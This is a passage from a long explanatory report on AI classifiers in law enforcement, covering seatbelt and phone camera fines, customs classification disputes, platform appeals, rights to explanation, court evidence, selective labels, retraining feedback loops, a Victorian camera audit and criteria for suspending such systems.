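| Law | A child moves the belt while the driver is watching the road | Yes, but the driver may have a defence |

The figures released in April did not divide the 2,043 cancellations in this way. Officials mostly talked about leniency. Smy's *State waives over 1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras* reports Whitby as saying that the department had waived fines for people caught "in quick succession" who had not known about the cameras. The state's premier, Roger Cook, gave a similar explanation in NetFM's *Millions of dollars in AI camera fines wiped*, which also describes a driver for whom the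 department withdrew every fine except the first.

In an extreme case from Wynne's report, a man who habitually wore his seatbelt under his arm passed the same camera on his way to work each day. In February, he received seven notices at once, and his demerit points reached 36, three times the limit. The model may have been right every time, but a police officer would have stopped him after the first offence and could have let him off with a warning. The state's road safety commissioner, Adrian Warner, acknowledged that this discretion "doesn't apply to the cameras" and wanted officials who issue fines to have more flexibility.

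A caution period partly solves this problem because drivers find out what the cameras detect before they face a penalty. The state used one again in June 2026 for new cameras on the Mitchell Freeway. A caution period doesn't help a driver who develops a bad habit later, so faster notices would also be useful.

Classifiers also misread images, though how often is unknown. *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny* (McArthur, 2026) describes a driver who said she was wearing her belt in the photograph used against her. Strong sunlight had made the strap look white, like her top, in the black-and-white image. Three weeks after she objected, she was still waiting for an answer. If she is right, the human checkers made the same mistake as the software, perhaps because they saw the same poor image.

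It is unclear how many fines the department cancelled because of exemptions. The transport minister said that people could appeal in "exceptional circumstances", which might cover a medical condition or hardship.

### Fines that prosecutors could not defend

The legal problem concerned passengers. Wynne reports on a mother whose 11-year-old daughter slipped an arm out of her seatbelt more than two hours into a drive. The photograph was good evidence of the belt's position, but it could not show whether the mother knew or what she could safely have done about it on a busy freeway.

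McArthur's main case was decided on the same point. Hugo Burton was driving in Brisbane when his passenger moved a fastened seatbelt under one arm. Burton represented himself in court in January 2026 and argued that he could not safely keep checking the belt. The magistrate dismissed the fine because the prosecution had not ruled out that Burton "honestly and reasonably believed" the belt was properly worn. She added that prosecutors would have some difficulty with any case in which the passenger's belt had stayed fastened.

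This may affect a large share of fines elsewhere. In neighbouring New South Wales, about 88% of camera seatbelt fines were for wearing a belt incorrectly, and nearly two-thirds of those concerned passengers, according to the NSW Government's *Buckle up*. So more than half of the state's camera seatbelt fines depended on the driver's responsibility for a passenger.

By September 2026, police prosecutors in Western Australia had dropped hundreds of disputed seatbelt cases. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said there was "no reasonable prospect" of conviction where drivers had reasonable defences, but warned that people could not just make up a story. In *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (Freeman, 2026), the opposition's road safety spokesperson complained that the government would not say how many cases prosecutors had dropped. Freeman also asked what would happen to people who had paid identical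 fines.

That question deserves an answer, whatever the political motive for asking it. When prosecutors conclude that they cannot prove a certain kind of case, the agency knows this but people with similar fines do not. It could search its records for fines that depend on the same element and write to everyone affected, including those who have paid. Keeping a separate record for each legal question, as recommended earlier, would make this search easy. Without such a search, only people who had the time and confidence to object would benefit.

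For about ten months, the authorities in Canberra issued seatbelt fines from cameras whose legal authorisation mentioned phones but not seatbelts. WhichCar reports that this cast doubt on around 13,000 fines. The authorities treated about 6,500 of them as settled because drivers had already paid, and kept the demerit points in place. An official said the pictures were correct but might not be admissible in court. A driver who received only the photograph could not have noticed the gap in the authorisation.

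Court statistics can also obscure how often prosecutors withdraw cases. An older answer to the Queensland Parliament covers 953 court cases over camera fines up to December 2022. Courts had convicted in 347 and acquitted in only two, but prosecutors had withdrawn another 335. The conviction rate was over 99% among cases that reached a verdict, but 51% when withdrawn cases are included.

Western Australia is nevertheless expanding the system. Four more fixed cameras were due to start issuing seatbelt and phone fines on 1 December 2026. In 6PR's *'Robodebt on wheels'* (2026), a campaigner says the system has issued roughly 85,000 fines so far. The nickname refers to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare debts, many of them not owed, and left recipients to disprove them.

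### A driver's phone in New South Wales

Cases about phone use while driving raise a question of proof more than one of responsibility. In June 2025, a camera on the Pacific Motorway in New South Wales photographed a driver, who was fined $410 for using a phone. He went to court and won. His lawyer, Avinash Singh, announced the result in May 2026 and said the court accepted that the prosecution "could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt" that the driver was touching the phone. *‘Unreliable’* (Cardinal, 2026) reports the case and relies on Singh for what happened in court.

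Rule 300 of the state's road rules forbids drivers from using a phone except in certain ways. Use includes holding the phone in the hand or operating its functions, so touching it is evidence of the offence. A driver may make calls, play audio or navigate with a phone in an approved mount. To apply the rule, a classifier would have to distinguish a hand on the phone from a hand near it, and then determine whether an exception applied.

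The acquittal does not prove that the camera was wrong, because a magistrate who thought it 80% likely that the driver was touching the phone would still have had to acquit. An agency retraining the model should therefore not use acquittals as reference labels for "no phone". It could mark such images as unproven and ask independent reviewers to label what is visible.

Singh, who represents drivers, wants the law to say that any doubt about an AI image counts in the driver's favour. Criminal courts already work that way, so the change would mainly affect the officials who issue and review fines. They could apply the same standard and send out fewer notices. Singh also says that the cameras often mistake wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones, but gives no error rate.

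### Customs protests and advance rulings

Importers have better-developed ways to dispute a classification. In the United States, an importer who disagrees with the final assessment of duty can file a protest within 180 days and ask for a review by officials at headquarters. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 3901-22-127609* (2025) shows how this works in a case about large LED screens for places such as sports arenas. The case does not involve AI.

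The importer had brought in 47 shipments of the panels and classified them as monitors designed for use with a computer, which are free of ordinary duty. Customs officials classified them as "other" monitors, which carry a 5% duty. The importer protested in October 2022, arguing that the decision conflicted with an earlier ruling on similar goods. It later met with the reviewing office by video and filed further arguments.

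The decision, issued in May 2025, depended on whether a shipment included suitable controllers, the separate devices the panels needed to convert the computer's signal and manage the picture. If it did, the panels and controllers counted as a single unit designed for use with a computer, and the importer won. Panels that arrived without controllers stayed in the 5% category. The written reasons quote the tariff, the international notes and earlier rulings, so another importer can work out how the reasoning would apply to its own screens.

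A driver with a seatbelt fine gets much less time than the importer and, judging by the process described above, a much less detailed explanation. But the importer's protest took almost 31 months and involved a lawyer. A 5% duty on a million dollars' worth of screens is $50,000, which is enough to justify hiring one. The same procedure would not be worthwhile for someone disputing $20 of duty on a parcel. If the protest fails, the importer can sue in the Court of International Trade, but generally has to pay the disputed duty first.

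An advance ruling avoids much of this delay. The importer describes the product, often sends a sample, and asks customs for a binding classification before the goods arrive. The rulings on phone protectors discussed earlier came from this kind of procedure. The procedure helps when customs uses a classifier because the importer can supply the decisive fact, such as the strength of an adhesive, before the model infers it from an invoice.

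Advance rulings work for products because the same item arrives many times. Nobody can request a ruling on how a passenger's seat belt will sit on a future trip. But police enforcing a weapons ban could invite manufacturers and owners to submit designs for a ruling, and publish the results.

### Appeals against online platforms

Online platforms make far more decisions than customs services do, and most involve little money for the user. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore gives users a cheaper, three-step way to challenge them.

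Under Article 17, a company that removes a post or suspends an account must usually give the user a specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, whether it used automated tools to find the content or make the decision, and the legal ground if it considers the content illegal. This covers the first two needs in the table above and part of the third.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform cannot decide complaints by software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The article does not require the reviewer to judge the post without seeing the first decision.

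Under Article 21, users can then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. They pay nothing or a nominal fee, while the platform pays most of the cost. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases. Its decision does not bind the platform, so a user who wins may still have to go to court to get a post restored.

According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Like Western Australia's 60%, this figure covers only people who pursued a challenge. It also depends on how each body handles cases where the platform does not respond. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, rules for the user by default if the platform does not provide the disputed content. Such a ruling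 is a good reason to criticise the platform for not cooperating, but it is not evidence of whether the post broke the law.

The usefulness of a right to complain also depends on what the form lets people write. In October 2025, the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. A user who had quoted a Nazi slogan to condemn it could request a review but could not explain the context.

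The right to reasons in Article 17 applies to hosting companies in general, including cloud storage, while the rights of appeal in Articles 20 and 21 apply only to platforms that spread content to the public, and most small platforms are exempt. A European parent who lost an account over private medical photographs, as the San Francisco father did, would be entitled to reasons but not to these two appeals. Even a successful appeal to the company would not withdraw a report the police had already received.

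### Rights to an explanation

European law also gives people some rights to an explanation, regardless of who made the decision. The most important ruling so far came in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she lacked the means to pay. When she asked how the assessment had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy.

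In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

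For a seatbelt camera, an explanation of this kind might be that the model would have cleared the picture if the strap had crossed the driver's shoulder. The driver could then check the photograph for a strap the model had missed. But these explanations describe the model's behaviour, which may not match the law. If a knife's owner learns that the model would have cleared the knife if it had a wooden handle, they know that the model relies on an irrelevant feature, but they still need to know which element of the statutory definition the knife meets.

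The ruling interprets Article 15 of the GDPR. The right it describes covers solely automated decisions, so an agency can argue that the right does not apply when a person meaningfully reviews the decision. The Law Enforcement Directive applies to police investigations, and its right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap because it also applies when a human makes the decision based on a model's output. A person affected by the decision can ask the agency for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

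Article 86's right to an explanation covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but other laws can restrict it. A tariff tool is probably outside the list, as explained earlier, and a seatbelt camera may be too. Article 86 also gives no right to have the decision changed.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendment that postponed the oversight duties to December 2027 does not appear to cover the chapter containing it. People may therefore already have the right formally, although the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have yet to take effect. An agency would be unwise to refuse an explanation because of this uncertainty, since it will have to provide such explanations within a year anyway.

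### Machine evidence in criminal courts

How much a defendant needs to challenge the model depends on what the prosecution uses as evidence. In the New South Wales phone case, the court could look at the photographs and judge for itself, so the software's accuracy hardly mattered. Accuracy matters much more when nobody in court can check the model's judgment by eye. If a prosecutor relies on a model's estimate that a person in an image is 16, or that two blurred faces match, that estimate is part of the evidence.

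To challenge a classifier's output, the defence needs information that only the prosecution or its supplier has. In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the accused. For a classifier, that could include the model version, the score and threshold, known faults, and test results on similar items. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of a face recognition search, including the software's error rate, because the defendant needed them to challenge the identification.

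Documents may not be enough. The woman whose belt blended into her top would learn more by testing the software on pictures of pale belts against white clothes in strong sun. A supplier may refuse access to protect its trade secrets, but a court can allow tests under a confidentiality order. Cost is a harder obstacle because an expert would charge far more than a $550 fine. An agency could pay an independent laboratory to test the system once, under the conditions that drivers complain about, and give the results to everyone who contests a fine.

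American judges have considered a rule for machine output offered as evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence normally requires an expert witness in federal court to have enough data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably. A party might avoid that test by presenting a machine's output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the output, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

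The federal judiciary published the draft rule in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual procedure, the rule then needs approval from several judicial bodies and the Supreme Court, and Congress gets time to object, so it could not take effect before December 2027. Even then, it would not help with most camera fines, because it applies only in federal courts and only when a party offers the machine's output as evidence. A prosecutor with a clear photograph does not need to mention the software.

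English law has made computer evidence harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement, partly because it was burdensome. Courts then applied a common law presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The Post Office cases show what can happen when the defendant can't get that evidence. Branch managers used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu that sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as losses that managers had to repay, and prosecuted many managers for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, and the Post Office brought most of those cases.

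Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for records that might reveal faults in the Horizon system. The trial went ahead without full disclosure, and in 2010 a jury convicted her of theft. She went to prison while pregnant. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs capable of causing false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021, and found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's faults. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

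The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. The Post Office also withheld information that it had a duty to disclose, and a different rule of evidence would not have stopped it from doing so. But the presumption made this failure to disclose more damaging, because defendants had to raise doubts about a system whose records their accuser controlled.

The Ministry of Justice began a review with a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025. The ministry asked how courts should treat evidence generated by software, and how to avoid requiring proof for every routine device. Bringing back the pre-2000 rule would be a poor solution for classifiers, because it required proof only that the computer was working properly. In the earlier example of a million items, the classifier was working properly, yet 91% of the items it flagged were lawful. The prosecution should have to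 give the court the classifier's error rate on items like the one in the case.

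## Checking the system after it goes into use

Builders can test a system before launch on items with known answers. After launch, most of the data come from enforcement, and an agency's case files can make a poor classifier look accurate. An agency that has to give a court the classifier's error rate will naturally look in those files, and so may report a rate that is too low.

### What case files leave out

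When officers open only the flagged parcels, they have no record of the flick knives that the model missed. Researchers call the resulting data selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can find out whether a defendant kept in jail would have returned for trial. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the same problem arises in medicine, where only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease, and that medical researchers have studied it since at least 1983.

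In a toy example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of case, and every accepted case turns out well. The records then contain only successes, whatever is true of the cases it rejected. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that missing labels can also be mistaken for a change in the world. If officers stop opening parcels from one country, seizures from there fall to zero even if just as many knives arrive.

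The labels on flagged items are unreliable too. The seatbelt fines in Western Australia showed that an unchallenged fine can be wrong. An officer's signature is weak evidence if the officer saw the model's answer first. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on doctors who use AI, describes a clinician who accepts 95% of the AI's suggestions without evaluating them. These acceptances contain almost no information, but a system that learns from them treats each one as an endorsement.

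| Entry in the file | What may have happened | Safer label |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Nobody looked | Unknown |
| Fine paid | Paying was easier than objecting | Uncontested |
| Flag confirmed by an officer | The officer followed the model | Confirmed, but not independently |
| Officer and model agreed, officer judged first | Two separate judgments matched | Usable as a reference label |

### Retraining on the model's own answers

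Suppose a model wrongly puts 100 weakly adhesive phone films under heading 39.19, and officers correct 20 of them. The other 80 enter the records with the wrong code. A new model trained on these records will learn the mistake. If the agency also tests models against these records, a model that gives those 80 films the right code will be marked wrong.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated this process with hospital records. Their model predicted whether intensive care patients would die within 48 hours, and they retrained it every year. In the simulation, every false alarm became the recorded outcome, as could happen if doctors stopped treating a patient whom the model had wrongly classed as dying. The model got worse at predicting the true outcomes, but its performance against the recorded outcomes could look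 stable or even improve. Hospitals often test a model in a "silent trial", where it runs but staff never see its output. Such a trial cannot reveal this problem because the output does not influence anyone.

The simulation mostly assumed the worst case, in which nobody corrects false alarms. Adam and colleagues also tried a version in which people corrected a random half of the errors. That model deteriorated less than one with a higher threshold that made half as many errors to begin with. Random corrections cover every kind of mistake, while a higher threshold removes only those with scores near the old threshold.

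Labels from people who have seen a model's suggestions can greatly inflate its test scores. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label quotations from community discussions by theme. When the workers labelled alone, their majority verdicts included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When they saw the suggestions, their verdicts included 81% to 87%. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text, although its answers were the same.

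Choosing themes is more subjective than most legal classification, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that experts might resist the suggestions better. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) provides some evidence that they do, since the 18 clinicians in the study mostly noticed when software had filled in the wrong labels.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a rough guide to how many independent labels a retrained model needs. If each round of training adds bias of at most *δ*, and the new data contain *m* labels from people and *k* from the model, the total added bias is at most

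*δ*(*m* + *k*) / *m*

The limit is 2*δ* when there are as many model labels as human labels, and 10*δ* when there are nine model labels for every human one. If an officer uncritically confirms a model's label, an agency using this formula should still count it as a model label.

### Sampling what the model cleared

The remedy for selective labels is to choose unflagged items at random and have people judge them blind, mixed in with flagged ones.

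Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 unflagged items and find no violations. The 3/*n* rule from the section on customs classification puts the upper limit on the share of violations at 3/3,000, or 0.1%, because a true share of 0.1% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time (0.999<sup>3,000</sup>). A million unflagged items could therefore still include 1,000 missed violations.

This limit is more useful when violations are common. In the earlier example of one million items, the classifier caught 95 of the 100 unlawful ones. A clean sample of 3,000 items would show only that its recall was above about 9%, because the result would be compatible with 1,000 misses. Showing that it had missed only a handful would take hundreds of thousands of checks. For traffic cameras, where offences are more common, the same sample is much more informative, as the Victorian figures below illustrate.

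An agency can use its reviewers more efficiently by having them focus on decisions with low confidence scores. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an expert review every decision whose score is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the others. If that share is 1%, an error found in a spot check counts as 100 errors, since about 99 like it probably went unseen. Each such error raises the threshold sharply, so the expert reviews more decisions. Errors found below the threshold lower it slightly. Over time, the share of errors that escape review approaches a target the agency has set, even if the confidence scores are poor.

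This guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With spot checks of 1% and 1,000 errors in total, the share that escapes could be more than ten percentage points from the target. The method also assumes that the expert is always right, so it cannot settle questions of definition, such as whether a tuna knife is a sword.

### The audit of Victoria's phone and seatbelt cameras

The Australian state of Victoria has used AI cameras to detect phone use and incorrectly worn seatbelts since 2023. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers*, a June 2026 report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, examines how the state runs the cameras.

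The Department of Justice and Community Safety is responsible for the programme, and Victoria Police decides whether to issue each fine. A contractor, Jenoptik, operates the cameras, manages the AI, and runs the IT systems that record and verify images and data. Jenoptik therefore holds most of the information needed to judge its own performance.

The contract sets targets that the department tracks with 21 indicators. Three concern speed, such as sending verified images to police within ten business days. Eight concern the performance of the cameras, the AI and the human reviewers, including a requirement for clear, usable images of at least 95% of passing cars. The other ten concern compliance with procedures, such as disaster recovery. Jenoptik reports on all of them every month. The department checks some results by sampling the data, but for others, which the audit does not identify,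 it accepted Jenoptik's figures without verifying them.

Between July 2023 and September 2025, the cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles. Of every 1,000, the AI sent 147 to human review, reviewers passed 7 to police, and police fined 6. About 4% of the AI's flags led to a fine, much as in Queensland. The AI rejected the other 853 of every 1,000, or 26.8 million vehicles in total. If a random sample of 3,000 of these showed no offence, the AI could have missed at most about 27,000 offences, compared with 188,493 fines. Its recall would then be at least 88%, assuming the fines were correct.

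The department retrieves images from the cameras to check the AI's accuracy, but the audit doesn't give the results. Privacy rules complicate the checks. Images that the AI rejects must normally be deleted within 24 hours, although the department and Jenoptik may keep some for up to six months for monitoring. The auditor found that the department had kept some test images for longer, and that Jenoptik's backups held images for seven years. Both have since deleted the old images. An agency under such rules cannot build a permanent test set from ordinary traffic, but it can keep the reviewers' verdicts after deleting the images and photograph volunteers for repeatable tests.

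In March 2024 the department approved a change to the AI, which Jenoptik tried on two cameras, but the department had no records of what happened after May. It could not be certain which version the cameras were using until it approved a new version in December 2025.

This makes the programme's apparent success hard to interpret. A government website reports that the share of road users breaking these rules fell from 0.69% in mid-2023 to 0.47% two years later. If that figure comes from the cameras, it would also fall if the AI began to miss more offences. In surveys, the share of drivers who admitted using a phone was 52% in both 2022 and 2024. The auditor's main conclusion was that the department does not know whether the cameras reduce deaths and injuries, partly because it collected no suitable data before the programme began.

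The auditor was more positive about human review and concluded that the process for verifying images works as intended. Several people check each image, and police have a reason to be careful because they bear the cost of defending fines in court. The auditor relied on documents, interviews, demonstrations and visits, and does not report independently re-examining images. The audit is therefore better evidence that the process is well designed than that the fines are accurate.

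The department agreed to verify Jenoptik's self-reported data and to review how long it keeps images. It only partly accepted the recommendation to measure and regularly report the cameras' effect on deaths and injuries. In *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit*, Smy quotes the department's complaint about "the representation of research estimates as targets". Victoria Police accepted two recommendations about how it chooses and documents camera sites, and acknowledged that these processes "could be improved".

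### When the law changes

A new legal text can suddenly make old labels wrong, as the American rule on gun kits showed. The next edition of the Harmonized System comes into force on 1 January 2028 and creates 428 subheadings and deletes 172, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*. The organisation has also published tables that connect the new codes to those of 2022. Its *Correlation Tables HS 2022* explains how to read them, and the examples show that old labels need different treatment depending on the change.

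| Type of change | Example | What to do with old labels |
|---|---|---|
| New number, same goods | 2931.51 to 2931.59 become 2931.81 to 2931.89 | Convert them automatically |
| One code splits | Electric toothbrushes move from 8509.80 to the new 8509.50 | Reread each product description |
| Same number, wider scope | 0708.90 gains immature soya beans from 1201.90 | Recheck products under both codes |
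| No complete map | A new heading, 21.07, covers dietary supplements from many chapters | Have experts classify them afresh |

A change in what a code covers is easy to miss because the code still exists. A check for invalid codes would not flag a toothbrush still classified under 8509.80. The tables that match old codes to new ones have no legal status, and they can list several old codes for one new code where countries currently disagree about how to classify goods.

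An agency could retest its model as follows:

1. List every affected code, including the national digits, and record which edition each existing label follows.
2. Convert the simple renumberings, and withdraw the other affected labels from training and testing.
3. Have experts label a sample of affected products under the new text, using the blind procedure described earlier for tariff codes.
4. Test the model separately on affected and unaffected products.
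5. Send affected products to officers until the model passes.
6. Keep the old version for disputes about earlier shipments.

The separate scores matter because overall accuracy can stay high even when the model gets every changed code wrong. If 5% of products change code and the model gets all of them wrong but 90% of the others right, its overall accuracy is still 85.5%. The experts should also start well before 2028, since no ordinary declarations will use the new codes before then.

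Countries can also change their own codes between editions. Hong Kong amended its entries for certain chemicals, telephone sets and fishing rods from January 2026, according to its Customs and Excise Department's *Amended imports and exports classification list to take effect in 2026*.

A new tariff normally doesn't affect old decisions, because they were right when officials made them. A court ruling can show that old decisions were wrong, because it usually declares what the law already meant. For example, the ruling that lock knives are not exempt would have meant that earlier labels treating them as exempt were wrong from the start. A new exception may depend on facts that nobody recorded, such as whether a sword was handmade, in which case experts cannot relabel the old photographs.

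### When people adapt

Accuracy can also fall when neither the model nor the law has changed. Sellers learn which product descriptions get through, and people who post online notice which wording stays up. Some want to evade the rules, while others copy a description because it clears customs faster. Either way, words that once distinguished lawful goods from unlawful ones no longer do.

Drivers also adapt to enforcement. After complaints about cameras on Victoria's Peninsula Link freeway, the state's Road Safety Camera Commissioner found no faults but concluded that drivers were slowing down at each camera and speeding up afterwards. Readings taken only at the cameras would have overstated how well drivers obeyed the speed limit.

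A reviewer who reads the same misleading description as the model will probably make the same mistake. Some of the random checks therefore have to use evidence other than the seller's description, which for a parcel means opening it. The agency should also watch for a sudden increase in near-identical descriptions or in scores just below the threshold. Either is a good reason to sample more of those items, though neither proves evasion.

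### When to suspend a system, and who decides

Victoria has several times stopped cameras or withdrawn fines. In 2003, police froze fines from 47 fixed speed cameras until the equipment had been verified. They planned to send the delayed fines if a camera proved accurate, according to GoAuto's *Victoria suspends speed cameras* (2003), so suspending fines does not have to mean cancelling them. In 2010, police switched off ten average-speed cameras on the Hume Freeway after finding that a clock error had caused nine wrong penalties since January 2008 (iTnews' *Camera fault blamed for Victorians' speeding fines*). CarAdvice's *Vic speed cameras remain off after nine in 68,000 drivers wrongly fined* puts the error rate at about 0.013% of drivers.

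Few AI classifiers could meet such a standard, and a clock error is much easier to prove than a mistaken judgment about a seatbelt. An agency therefore needs to decide in advance what would make it stop using a classifier. The following signs would justify at least a partial suspension.

| Sign | What to suspend | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which version is running | Penalties based on the model | Identify the version and test it |
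| The law has changed since the last test | Decisions that depend on the changed element | Pass the retest |
| Blind samples show more errors than the agency's written limit | Penalties for that type of item | Correct the fault and draw a new sample |
| Reviewers accept most planted errors | Penalties that rely on their review | Improve the review and repeat the test |
| Prosecutors cannot prove a type of case | New penalties of that type | Find a way to obtain the missing evidence |

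Stopping the penalty does not always require stopping the classifier. Camera operators can go back to sending cautions, and customs officers can classify the affected goods themselves. Switching off a filter for child abuse imagery could leave a child in danger, so it makes more sense to keep the filter running and add human checks before any report.

Delay in checking also causes problems. Cunningham (2026) reports in *C&AG* that defects in two Irish speed cameras invalidated more than 2,700 offences. The authorities had to remove penalty points, and the invalid fines totalled hundreds of thousands of euros.

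The manager who runs the system should be able to stop it immediately, as Victoria's police did in 2010. But that manager may be reluctant to admit a fault, a contractor may lose money, and the government may be counting on the fines. In its business case for phone and seatbelt cameras, Victoria expected $81 million from fines by June 2025. An independent body should therefore also be able to order a suspension, and the system should not restart without its approval.

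Victoria's Road Safety Camera Commissioner, who handled quality assurance, investigations and complaints, came close to this role. In 2022, the commissioner recommended withdrawing fines from a Frankston camera that enforced a newly lowered speed limit, and police agreed, according to Bayside News' *Fines from Frankston's notorious speed camera waived* (2022). Zachariah's *Speed camera commissioner role axed by Victorian Government* reports that the state has since abolished the office to "streamline governance". The Victorian Government's *Road safety camera system oversight* says that independent performance reviews will continue. The Auditor-General also remains, but the audit of the phone and seatbelt cameras took 11 months, which is too slow when a faulty system is issuing fines every day.
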